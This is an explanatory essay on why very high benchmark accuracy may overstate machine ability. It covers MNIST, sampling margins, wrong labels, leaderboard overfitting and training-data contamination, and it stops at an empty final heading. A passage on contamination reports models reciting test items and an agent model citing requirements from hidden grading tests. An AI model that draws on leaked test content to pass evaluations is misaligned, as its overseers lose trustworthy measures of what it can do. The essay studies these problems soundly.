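# Why high accuracy on a fixed benchmark can mislead about machine intelligence

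## What a benchmark score is and what it is asked to show

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same items to different systems and compare the results. The most common score is accuracy, the share of items that a system answers correctly. The error rate is the share it answers wrongly, so a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy gets one item in a thousand wrong. Chief executives also recite these scores to shareholders, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Many people take a very high score as a sign that the machine has mastered its task, or even that it is intelligent. Whether they are right depends largely on facts that the score does not include.

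Many benchmarks test classification. The system receives an input, such as an image, and must assign it to one class from a fixed list; the correct class is the item's label. In machine learning, a program does not follow hand-written rules for this task but adjusts many internal values until its outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, the training data. The result is a model. A model could do well on its training data by memorising it, so developers keep other labelled examples, the test set or held-out set, out of training and use them only for scoring. Hardt calls the split "one simple trick": developers can do anything with the training set, and their models are then compared on the test set.

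### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list four components of a benchmark of this kind: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and test items, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. The problem is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The metric is accuracy, and a public leaderboard still tracks the results.

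MNIST is small and old enough that researchers know its construction in unusual detail. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced each image to its source in a larger collection from NIST, the US standards institute. Census Bureau employees had written NIST's training digits, and high school students had written its test digits, which were much harder to read. MNIST's makers wanted their training and test sets to resemble each other, so they included digits from both groups in each set. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a slightly larger frame. They prepared 60,000 test images but kept only 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time were slow.

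*An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that simple methods reach 97 or 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Convolutional networks, a neural network design that suits images, pass 99 per cent. An and colleagues trained many such networks and combined their predictions by voting. A vote among three networks reached 99.87 per cent, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and a two-stage vote among nine reached 99.91 per cent, or 9 mistakes. Researchers now regard MNIST as too easy and essentially solved.

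### From the test set to new cases

The score itself is a plain average. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the empirical error of a model $f$ as

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $D_e$ is the test set, $|D_e|$ is the number of items in it, $x_i$ is an input (one image), and $y_i$ is its label. The function $\ell$ compares the model's answer with the label. For accuracy, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the empirical error is the error rate. The best result of An and colleagues has an empirical error of 9/10,000, or 0.0009.

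Hardly anyone cares about those 10,000 images for their own sake, since their labels have been public for decades. What matters is how the model would do on digits it has yet to meet. The corresponding quantity is the expected error:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The expected error is the average error over the whole data distribution. That distribution is the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the test items came, and $X$ and $Y$ stand for an input and label drawn at random from it. Nobody has the whole population, so we can only estimate the expected error, using the empirical error.

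Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the estimate is a sound one:

1. The test data are independent of the model. Training on the test items breaks this condition.
2. The items are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. There are enough items.

If all three conditions hold, then by the law of large numbers the test-set average approximates the population average, with a sampling error that shrinks as items are added. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, some dependence between the model and the test data may only widen the margin of error.

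MNIST strains the independence condition in a way that is easy to miss. An and colleagues did not train on the test images, but they did use them to choose. For each network in the two-stage votes they saved whichever version had scored best on the test set during training, and for their best case they then combined the groups that had scored best. When they combined networks at random in the same two-stage design, the votes averaged about 99.81 per cent, which is roughly 19 mistakes against the record's 9. Some of that gap may be real quality and some of it luck with these particular images. The test set cannot separate the two, because the same images served for choosing and for scoring. (The paper reports the averages openly, which is why anyone can see this.)

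The draws are not quite independent either. Yadav and Bottou found that 5,001 of the test images look like random picks from 250 students, while the other 4,999 are consecutive images from only 48 census employees. Two sevens by the same person are weaker evidence about how people write sevens than two by different people. Yadav and Bottou are not very worried, because the employees' digits are so clean that they add little to the total error. But in that case nearly all the errors come from the students' half, and the same model's error rate would nearly double if it were tested on the students' digits alone. The 99.9 per cent is the accuracy on a half-and-half mixture of writers that MNIST's makers chose for convenience. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out about another dataset, the assumption of a single distribution cannot be tested directly, and it restricts the population for which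 the estimate is valid.

### Four claims and what each one needs

People seldom use a benchmark score only to estimate a system's expected error. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, published by the research group Epoch AI, argues that a good benchmark is useful for more than finding out whether AI can do one specific task. People often use a score like 99.9 per cent to support one of four claims, each stronger than the last: the system got these items right, it would do as well on new items of the same kind, it is competent at the task in practice, and it is intelligent.

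Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from the theory of psychological testing a schema that fits all four:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions, and $I$ is the inference somebody wants to draw. The scores support the inference only when combined with the assumptions, and a stronger claim needs more assumptions.

| Claim | What must hold besides the score |
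|---|---|
| It got these items right | The labels are correct and the scoring worked |
| It would do as well on fresh items of the same kind | Also: test data independent of the model, independent draws from one distribution, enough items |
| It is competent at the task in use | Also: similar results on related problems, data and metrics; a benchmark that captures the essentials of the task; a sound rule for acting on the output |
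| It is intelligent | Also: a theory of intelligence that links it to measurable behaviour, and test items that sample that behaviour |

A better score improves $M(F)$ but does not change $A$. A model that goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy makes a tenth as many mistakes on the test, but its developers still have to show that the test resembles the work. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended claim, listing its conditions, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can bring down the whole structure.

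The claim about fresh items is the easiest to check directly, and Yadav and Bottou checked it for MNIST. MNIST's makers had set aside 50,000 test digits that were later lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them from the NIST originals by working out the old image-processing steps. They trained a variant of LeNet5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, on the official training set. Its error rate was 0.82 per cent on the official test images and 1.08 per cent on the recovered ones. On rebuilt copies of the official 10,000 images it was 0.81 per cent, so flaws in the reconstruction do not explain the difference. The error rate was about a third higher on the recovered digits, but accuracy fell only from 99.18 to 98.92 per cent. The margin of error on the smaller official test could account for much of that gap, so the claim roughly holds for this network.

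Inferring from a benchmark score that a model will be competent in use is a much larger step. Suppose an office wants software to read handwritten amounts on forms. Each MNIST image contains a single digit, already cut out and centred. The office's software has to find the digits, separate the ones that touch, and handle entries that aren't digits, such as "n/a". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset. A model can fit that specification very closely and still handle the problem badly.

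Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error in the original software left MNIST's digits, on average, half a pixel off centre. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the official test, so some of a high MNIST score comes from matching an old bug. That doesn't help an office whose scanner centres its images properly. More generally, the cases a model is used on may differ from those in the test, which researchers call distribution shift.

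The metric can also fail to match the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a large benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes and get five guesses at each. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct. Five reasonable guesses about a dog in a street count as an error if none of them names the exact breed. Even with a sensible metric, deciding whether to deploy a system raises the further questions of whether acting on its output serves the purpose, whether it treats different groups fairly, and whether it harms the wider system around it.

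A claim about intelligence goes even further beyond the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka class such abilities as theoretical properties, which a tester cannot observe and has to infer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. To establish it, they argue, researchers need a theory that specifies the ability and relates it to others, and test items that sample the behaviour the theory identifies. A test can fail because it leaves out part of the ability, or because something irrelevant to the ability raises or lowers the scores. Psychologists have worked on this for decades with human subjects and still find these conditions hard to meet. With language models, it is unclear whether the comparison with human cognition is even meaningful. The nature of intelligence remains in dispute, but it is hard to think of a theory on which sorting 10,000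 digits would be an adequate sample of it.

### Why the field adopted fixed tests

Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of testing on fixed datasets in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and sent his dataset to other researchers by post. But fixed tests became the norm only in the late 1980s, when mistrust led the field to organise itself around scores despite how much they leave open.

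Early AI researchers made ambitious promises. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. When such promises failed, the government cut funding, and officials had no agreed way to measure progress. John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that the field was drawn to the glamour of theory and neglected actual performance. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* presents the common task framework as a response to that complaint, and credits it chiefly to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. Under the framework, researchers all worked on the same well-defined problem with the same data, and compared their results by scores on unseen data. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that evaluation "was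 not a thing" when Kenneth Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. They say that Wayne restarted funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time.

The first tests were small. Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, documents DARPA's speech recognition benchmarks of 1987 and 1988 for the National Bureau of Standards. In March 1987 the company BBN ran its system on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers. By June 1988 the test had 300 sentences from twelve speakers, and researchers had agreed on a training set of 72 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test. The bureau also wrote common scoring software, partly because the laboratories followed different conventions. For example, San Diego was one word in the reference vocabulary but two in BBN's system.

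Independent draws were difficult to get even in the first test. Pallett acknowledged that its supposedly random sentences were typically the first 25 on each speaker's tape, and that speakers tended to read more carefully at the start of a session than at the end.

The scheme still worked. According to an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), it began as a guard against fraud and proved a remarkably good way for researchers to exchange methods. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending it to science and engineering, and cites the statistician David Donoho's view that it is a primary reason for machine learning's success.

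Fixed tests worked by narrowing the question. A funder who could not judge whether a machine understood speech could check how many words it got right in 300 sentences. With language models, the question has become broad again. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that new benchmarks are regularly introduced and beaten, and that their makers offer them as measures of anything from specialist expertise to "general intelligence". Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers are now using benchmark scores to make the broad claims that fixed tests were meant to replace.

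## How much a score of 99.9 per cent can establish

A system that scores 99.9 per cent on a test of 10,000 items has made ten mistakes, and any estimate of its error rate rests on those ten. On another 10,000 items from the same population, it might easily have made seven mistakes or fourteen. The answer key may also be wrong on some items, and a dozen wrong labels can affect the score as much as the system's own mistakes.

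### The margin around ten errors

Suppose the test meets the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for a sound estimate. If the expected error is $p$ and the test has $n$ items, the number of errors $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the values of $p$ that are compatible with the observed count. For ten errors in 10,000, the lower end is the value at which a test would produce ten or more errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 4.8 errors per 10,000. The upper end is the value at which a test would produce ten or fewer errors only 2.5 per cent of the time, which is about 18.4 errors per 10,000. The interval for accuracy therefore runs from 99.82 to 99.95 per cent.

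So the true error rate could be anywhere from half the measured rate to nearly double it. The "95 per cent" describes the procedure. If many laboratories drew fresh test sets and computed intervals this way, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value. The same score on a larger test would give a narrower interval.

| Items in the test | Errors at 99.9 per cent | 95 per cent interval for accuracy |
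|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.44 to 99.997 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.82 to 99.95 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99.88 to 99.92 |

The interval in the middle row is probably too narrow for MNIST, because the dataset's images are not quite independent draws. One student who writes sevens in an unusual way can cause a system to make several errors.

### A lead of four images

An and colleagues' two voting ensembles scored 99.87 and 99.91 per cent on MNIST, making 13 and 9 errors respectively. Their separate confidence intervals (6.9 to 22.2 errors and 4.1 to 17.1) overlap heavily, but comparing these intervals discards information, because both ensembles were tested on the same 10,000 images.

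A paired test compares two systems on the same images and counts only the images that exactly one system reads correctly. If the systems are equally good, each of these images is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability that fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

The two scores limit how many errors the systems can share but do not determine the exact number. In the best case for the leader, its rival also makes all nine of its errors, so the systems disagree on four images and the leader is right on all four. Four fair coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight. In the worst case, the systems share no errors and the leader is right on 13 of the 22 disagreements. Twenty-two fair tosses split at least that unevenly about 52 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require a probability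 below 5 per cent. To reach that, the leader would need to be at least six images ahead, even if it were right on every disagreement.

The gap could therefore be due to chance, even before accounting for the fact that An and colleagues picked their best networks using these same images. It may still be real. If the errors kept the same proportions on a bigger test, the lead would become statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with about 15,000 images in the best case and about 53,000 in the worst.

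Some researchers report margins of error. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives an interval beside each accuracy, and its two leading models both score 96.2 per cent, with an interval of 96.0 to 96.3.

### When the answer key is wrong

So far this section has assumed that the labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked that assumption for ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They could not check every item by hand, because one dataset alone holds 50 million drawings. Instead, they used a model to estimate the probability of every class for each item, without training it on that item's label. They then flagged the items where the model confidently predicted a class different from the label. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for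 small paid tasks, judged each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15 per cent in MNIST to about 10 per cent in the drawings. These are minimum figures because they exclude wrong labels that the model did not flag. For ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in about 6 per cent of images. Experts then spent longer on a random selection of the unflagged images and found problems with 16 per cent of them, which brings the total nearer 20 per cent. In most of these cases, two classes fitted the picture equally well.

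MNIST had the cleanest labels. The model flagged 100 of the 10,000 test images, and the workers upheld the original label for 85 of them. Of the other 15, a majority of workers agreed on a different digit for ten and rejected both suggested digits for three. The workers did not reach agreement on the remaining two.

A perfect reader, who sees in every image what careful people see, would lose fifteen marks to the fifteen wrong labels and score 99.85 per cent. Both of the votes described above score higher. The one with nine errors must have matched the wrong label on at least six of the fifteen images. If only the ten labels with an agreed correction count as wrong, the perfect reader scores 99.90 per cent, which is still below the record.

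When a system agrees with a wrong label, it is hard to know why for any one image. The system may have been lucky on an ambiguous scrawl, or researchers may have chosen the network for its test score. It is also unclear what counts as a wrong label, because MNIST's labels come from the digits printed on forms for people to copy. If someone meant to write a 4 but produced what everyone reads as a 9, the label matches what the writer intended but not what the image shows.

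If a system has ten scored errors on a test with fifteen wrong labels, it may have misread anywhere from 5 to 25 images. The number is 5 if all ten scored errors were correct readings of mislabelled images and the system matched the other five wrong labels. It is 25 if all ten errors were real and the system also matched all fifteen wrong labels. This uncertainty adds to the sampling margin and does not shrink when the test includes more items with the same share of wrong labels.

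Wrong labels did less damage to rankings. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the labels left their order largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images whose labels the workers had corrected, the order nearly reversed. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th under the corrected labels, while the smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet-large had reproduced the wrong label on 20 per cent of these images, and ResNet-18 on 7 per cent. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that large models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, and that years of tuning models to improve test scores reinforced this. Their method may explain part of the reversal, because they used a ResNet-50 to select the images and propose the corrections, which could favour similar networks. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of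 mislabelled images rose from about 3 to 9 per cent.

### What remains after cleaning

Two teams went through the last few errors of very accurate systems by hand, and both found that some were mistakes in the answer key and others were mistakes by the systems.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every apparent mistake that a large image model, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Experts had previously listed all the acceptable labels they could find for each image, and by that list the model scored 96.3 per cent, with 676 mistakes. A panel of five reviewers discussed the difficult cases. To decide whether one yellow car was a taxi, they identified the city from a bridge in the background. They judged that 298 of the 676 were correct, unclear, or due to a faulty label. Counting only the remaining 378 as mistakes raised the model's accuracy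 to 97.9 per cent.

About 40 per cent of the remaining mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. For example, the model labelled a piece of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. On a subset of 1,000 images, ViT-3B scored 97.8 per cent, slightly above the best human labeller's 97.4. It matched a trained person on average but still made mistakes that such a person would not make. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. The best of the other models they tried got 42 right.

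The panel's work also changed how ViT-3B compared with a second model, Greedy Soups. Before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups was right on 209 images that ViT-3B had missed and wrong on 170 that ViT-3B had got right. Fair coin tosses give a split that uneven about one time in twenty. The panel then found that 92 of Greedy Soups' 198 new answers were correct or were for images with problematic labels. That left Greedy Soups with 249 errors against ViT-3B's 378, a difference far outside the range of chance, and most of this improvement had not shown up under the old answer key.

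*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reported the same limit two years earlier. Several models' predictions matched fresh human judgements better than ImageNet's original labels did.

Reviews of this kind are also biased. The panel looked only at images the models had apparently got wrong, so it could remove unfair penalties but seldom undeserved credit. If every model's prediction matches a wrong label, the reviewers never see the image. The MNIST arithmetic shows that at least one system's predictions do match some wrong labels.

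The answer keys of language benchmarks have similar faults, as do the automatic tests that judge programs in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong, corrected wrong answers and removed badly posed questions. One removed problem changes the number of cattle stalls from ten to twenty halfway through. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be attainable.

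When 26 faulty questions were removed from a set of 300 taken from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. The models were all available by January 2025. About half of their apparent errors were therefore real. The share was less than a quarter on SVAMP, another arithmetic set, and 90 per cent on a set of pronoun puzzles. Because the share varies so much between benchmarks, no standard discount for bad labels can be applied.

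On the 274 clean GSM8K questions, the best two models made one error each and the worst made 19. Several models made none on the simplest arithmetic set, but a model with an error rate of about 2 per cent could still answer all 150 of its questions correctly. Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can be no fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20 per cent of similar problems with a prime number as the answer. Developers who attributed the last 5 per cent of errors to bad labels would have missed this pattern.

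### Rankings survive noise better than levels do

Cleaning labels is expensive, and some researchers think that benchmark makers do too much of it. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt's group argues that noisy labels are no obstacle to reliable benchmarking. The argument concerns rankings, and for two-class problems it is simple. If each label is correct with probability $q$, regardless of the item and of the system's answer, then a system with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of

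$$\tilde{a} = qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (2q-1)\,a + (1-q)$$

The system scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. As long as $q$ is above one half, a higher $a$ gives a higher $\tilde{a}$. With 80 per cent of labels correct, systems with true accuracies of 90 and 85 per cent would score about 74 and 71 per cent. Both scores are far too low, but the better system still scores higher. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents this preservation of the expected order as a basic result of the field.

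Benchmark makers commonly pay several people to label each item and take the majority label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for a large enough budget, a maker who wants to pick the better of two classifiers should instead buy one label each for more items. Suppose again that each label is right 80 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which widens the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of 1.32. But the same budget now covers only a third as many items, so the test's random error grows by a factor of about 1.73, which outweighs the wider gap.

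Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible, using images from a noisy web crawl that people had not checked. The main network designs of the ImageNet years, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

None of this helps in interpreting the level of a score near 100 per cent. In the formula, a perfect system scores exactly $q$, so working back from a score to the true accuracy requires knowing $q$ extremely precisely. A measured 99.8 per cent means perfection if 0.2 per cent of the labels are wrong, and one error in a thousand if 0.1 per cent are wrong. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to do the careful label checking that the one-label recipe skips. Dorner and Hardt themselves say that their advice does not apply when the precise error rate matters more than the ranking.

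When scores are near 100 per cent, even the ranking of systems may be wrong. The theorem covers two classes, and Dorner and Hardt leave open whether it holds for more. It also assumes that labels are right more often than not where the systems disagree, and that label errors do not favour the worse system. When two systems read every clear image correctly, they can disagree only on the doubtful ones. On MNIST, if the fifteen labels are wrong, the record vote scores six images higher than the perfect reader.

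## Whether the system had already met the test

A test is no longer unseen once researchers reuse it to choose between models, as An and colleagues did with MNIST. Its items can also enter the training data, a problem called contamination, or developers can train a model on the kind of task the test contains.

### Choosing models by their test scores

Some reuse does little harm. Suppose researchers fix $k$ models before anyone looks at a test set of $n$ items, and then score them all. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

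$$\Pr\{\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error. With 10,000 items, it is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 3.0 points for a million. The difference is this small because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $k$. Near 100 per cent accuracy, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit. If the best of a million such models made ten errors in 10,000 items, its true accuracy would still be above about 99.6 per cent, with the same 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

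The bound no longer holds when researchers choose each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones, because each score reveals a little about the test's labels. Suppose a competitor with no skill submits 1,000 lists of coin-toss answers to a two-class test with 10,000 hidden labels. Each list scores close to 50 per cent. The competitor reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50 per cent, then takes the majority answer for each item across all 1,000 lists. Each list now agrees with the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. The combined answers score about 60 per cent on this test but would do no better than chance on new items. The bound would allow an error of only 2.3 points for 1,001 models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt note that on an ordinary leaderboard the possible error grows with the square root of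 the number of submissions.

Their remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors less feedback. The leaderboard shows the lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than a fixed step, the program publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it publishes the old rate again. Nearly all the coin-toss lists would get the same reply, so the competitor could not tell which ones to reverse. With a step of one percentage point, there can be at most about 100 improvements, which limits the number of different sequences of feedback a competitor could receive. That limits the number of models anyone could build in response, and the bound for fixed models then covers all of them.

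Blum and Hardt prove that, with their Ladder method, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, however competitors choose their submissions. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items. The guarantee therefore rules out gross inflation but is far too coarse to separate 99.8 from 99.9 per cent. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that lets competitors overfit severely when the test is small.

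In practice, people overfit much less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits every test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. If competitors had fitted their models to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

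In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public test scores were mostly not inflated. The average gap between public and private scores was usually within two points, and was about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a faulty data split, three had very small test sets, and one used recordings from only seven people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this result as deeply surprising, along with the similar finding that ImageNet models kept nearly the same ranking on new images.

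The result is less comforting for a score of 99.9 per cent. Among the top tenth of submissions to one popular competition, public scores overstated private ones by about one point. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably call that small, since accuracy was around 55 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, one point is ten times the error rate. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest 10,000 items as a sensible minimum, and some well-known tests are much smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also lists competitions with wide gaps between public and private scores, including one on brain tumours.

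### New questions to match the old ones

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, uses so much text that published test questions easily end up in the training data. If a model has memorised the answer to a question, getting it right is no evidence of how the model would do on new questions.

One way to check is to write new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Hired writers looked at three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any on which the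 two answers differed. It then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

The new problems seem to have matched the old ones closely. Workers asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

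| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

With tests of this size, a gap of less than about three points could be due to chance. Some larger gaps are also unreliable because they depend on the wording of the prompt. With a second prompt format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above seven. DeepSeek-Math went from doing 3.1 points better on the new problems to doing 6.4 points worse.

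The strongest models of 2024 showed no clear drop on the new problems. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. If they are right, a model could have seen the test and still show no drop. A drop also doesn't mean that a model can only recite, since every model solved some of the new problems and Phi-2, which dropped six points, solved half of them.

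*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2019 to 2024 papers of JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance examination, with their scores on the May 2025 paper. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the new paper, o3 4.7 lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 lower, while openly available models scored about the same or slightly higher. Only 190 questions came from the new paper, which gives a margin of error of nearly six points at 80 per cent accuracy, so the drops are consistent with either modest contamination or none.

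### Looking for traces of the test

Developers can search their own training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for passages that were identical, nearly identical or similar in meaning. Searches for identical wording miss paraphrases and translations. Developers must also decide how much overlap to tolerate. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) cites the Tulu 3 developers, who excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2 per cent of their evaluation suite.

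Outsiders seldom have a model's training data, so they must look for signs of the test in its behaviour, such as an unusually high probability for the test's exact text. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's accuracy dropped a lot even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' accuracy barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Text can also get a high probability just because it is predictable.

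Another check hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the subject matter alone, so an exact match suggests that the model has memorized the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this check to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models correctly filled in far fewer hidden options in newly generated questions than in established benchmarks. The paper also suggests that patterns among the options may have made some of the new ones guessable, which would produce false alarms.

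Researchers can also change the words in a problem while keeping its logic. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) did this with a set of logic puzzles, making changes such as replacing "animal" with "angel". Falcon3 10B scored significantly lower on the reworded puzzles, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. A model could also pass this check if it had learned the puzzles' template from the original items.

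The most direct evidence that a model has already met a test is that it can recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it answered. The paper counted another test item as leaked only if the model then wrote out the item's complete question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80 per cent of GSM8K and 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8 per cent of GSM8K and 9 per cent of HumanEval.

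The investigators then marked every leaked item as wrong and recomputed the scores. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. On GSM8K, ERNIE fell from 91 to 17 per cent. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could have solved some of the leaked items unaided.

A model's ability to recite a test item is imperfect evidence that it trained on that item. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, but that benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can produce one sentence by altering the other. A model may also have trained on an item without ever reproducing it word for word.

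*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for traces of benchmark tests in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. In nine of 63 tasks, the model mentioned what appeared to be requirements from the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so in one. When asked separately to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for each voice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable, and infers that contamination can rarely be ruled out.

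### Practising the kind of task

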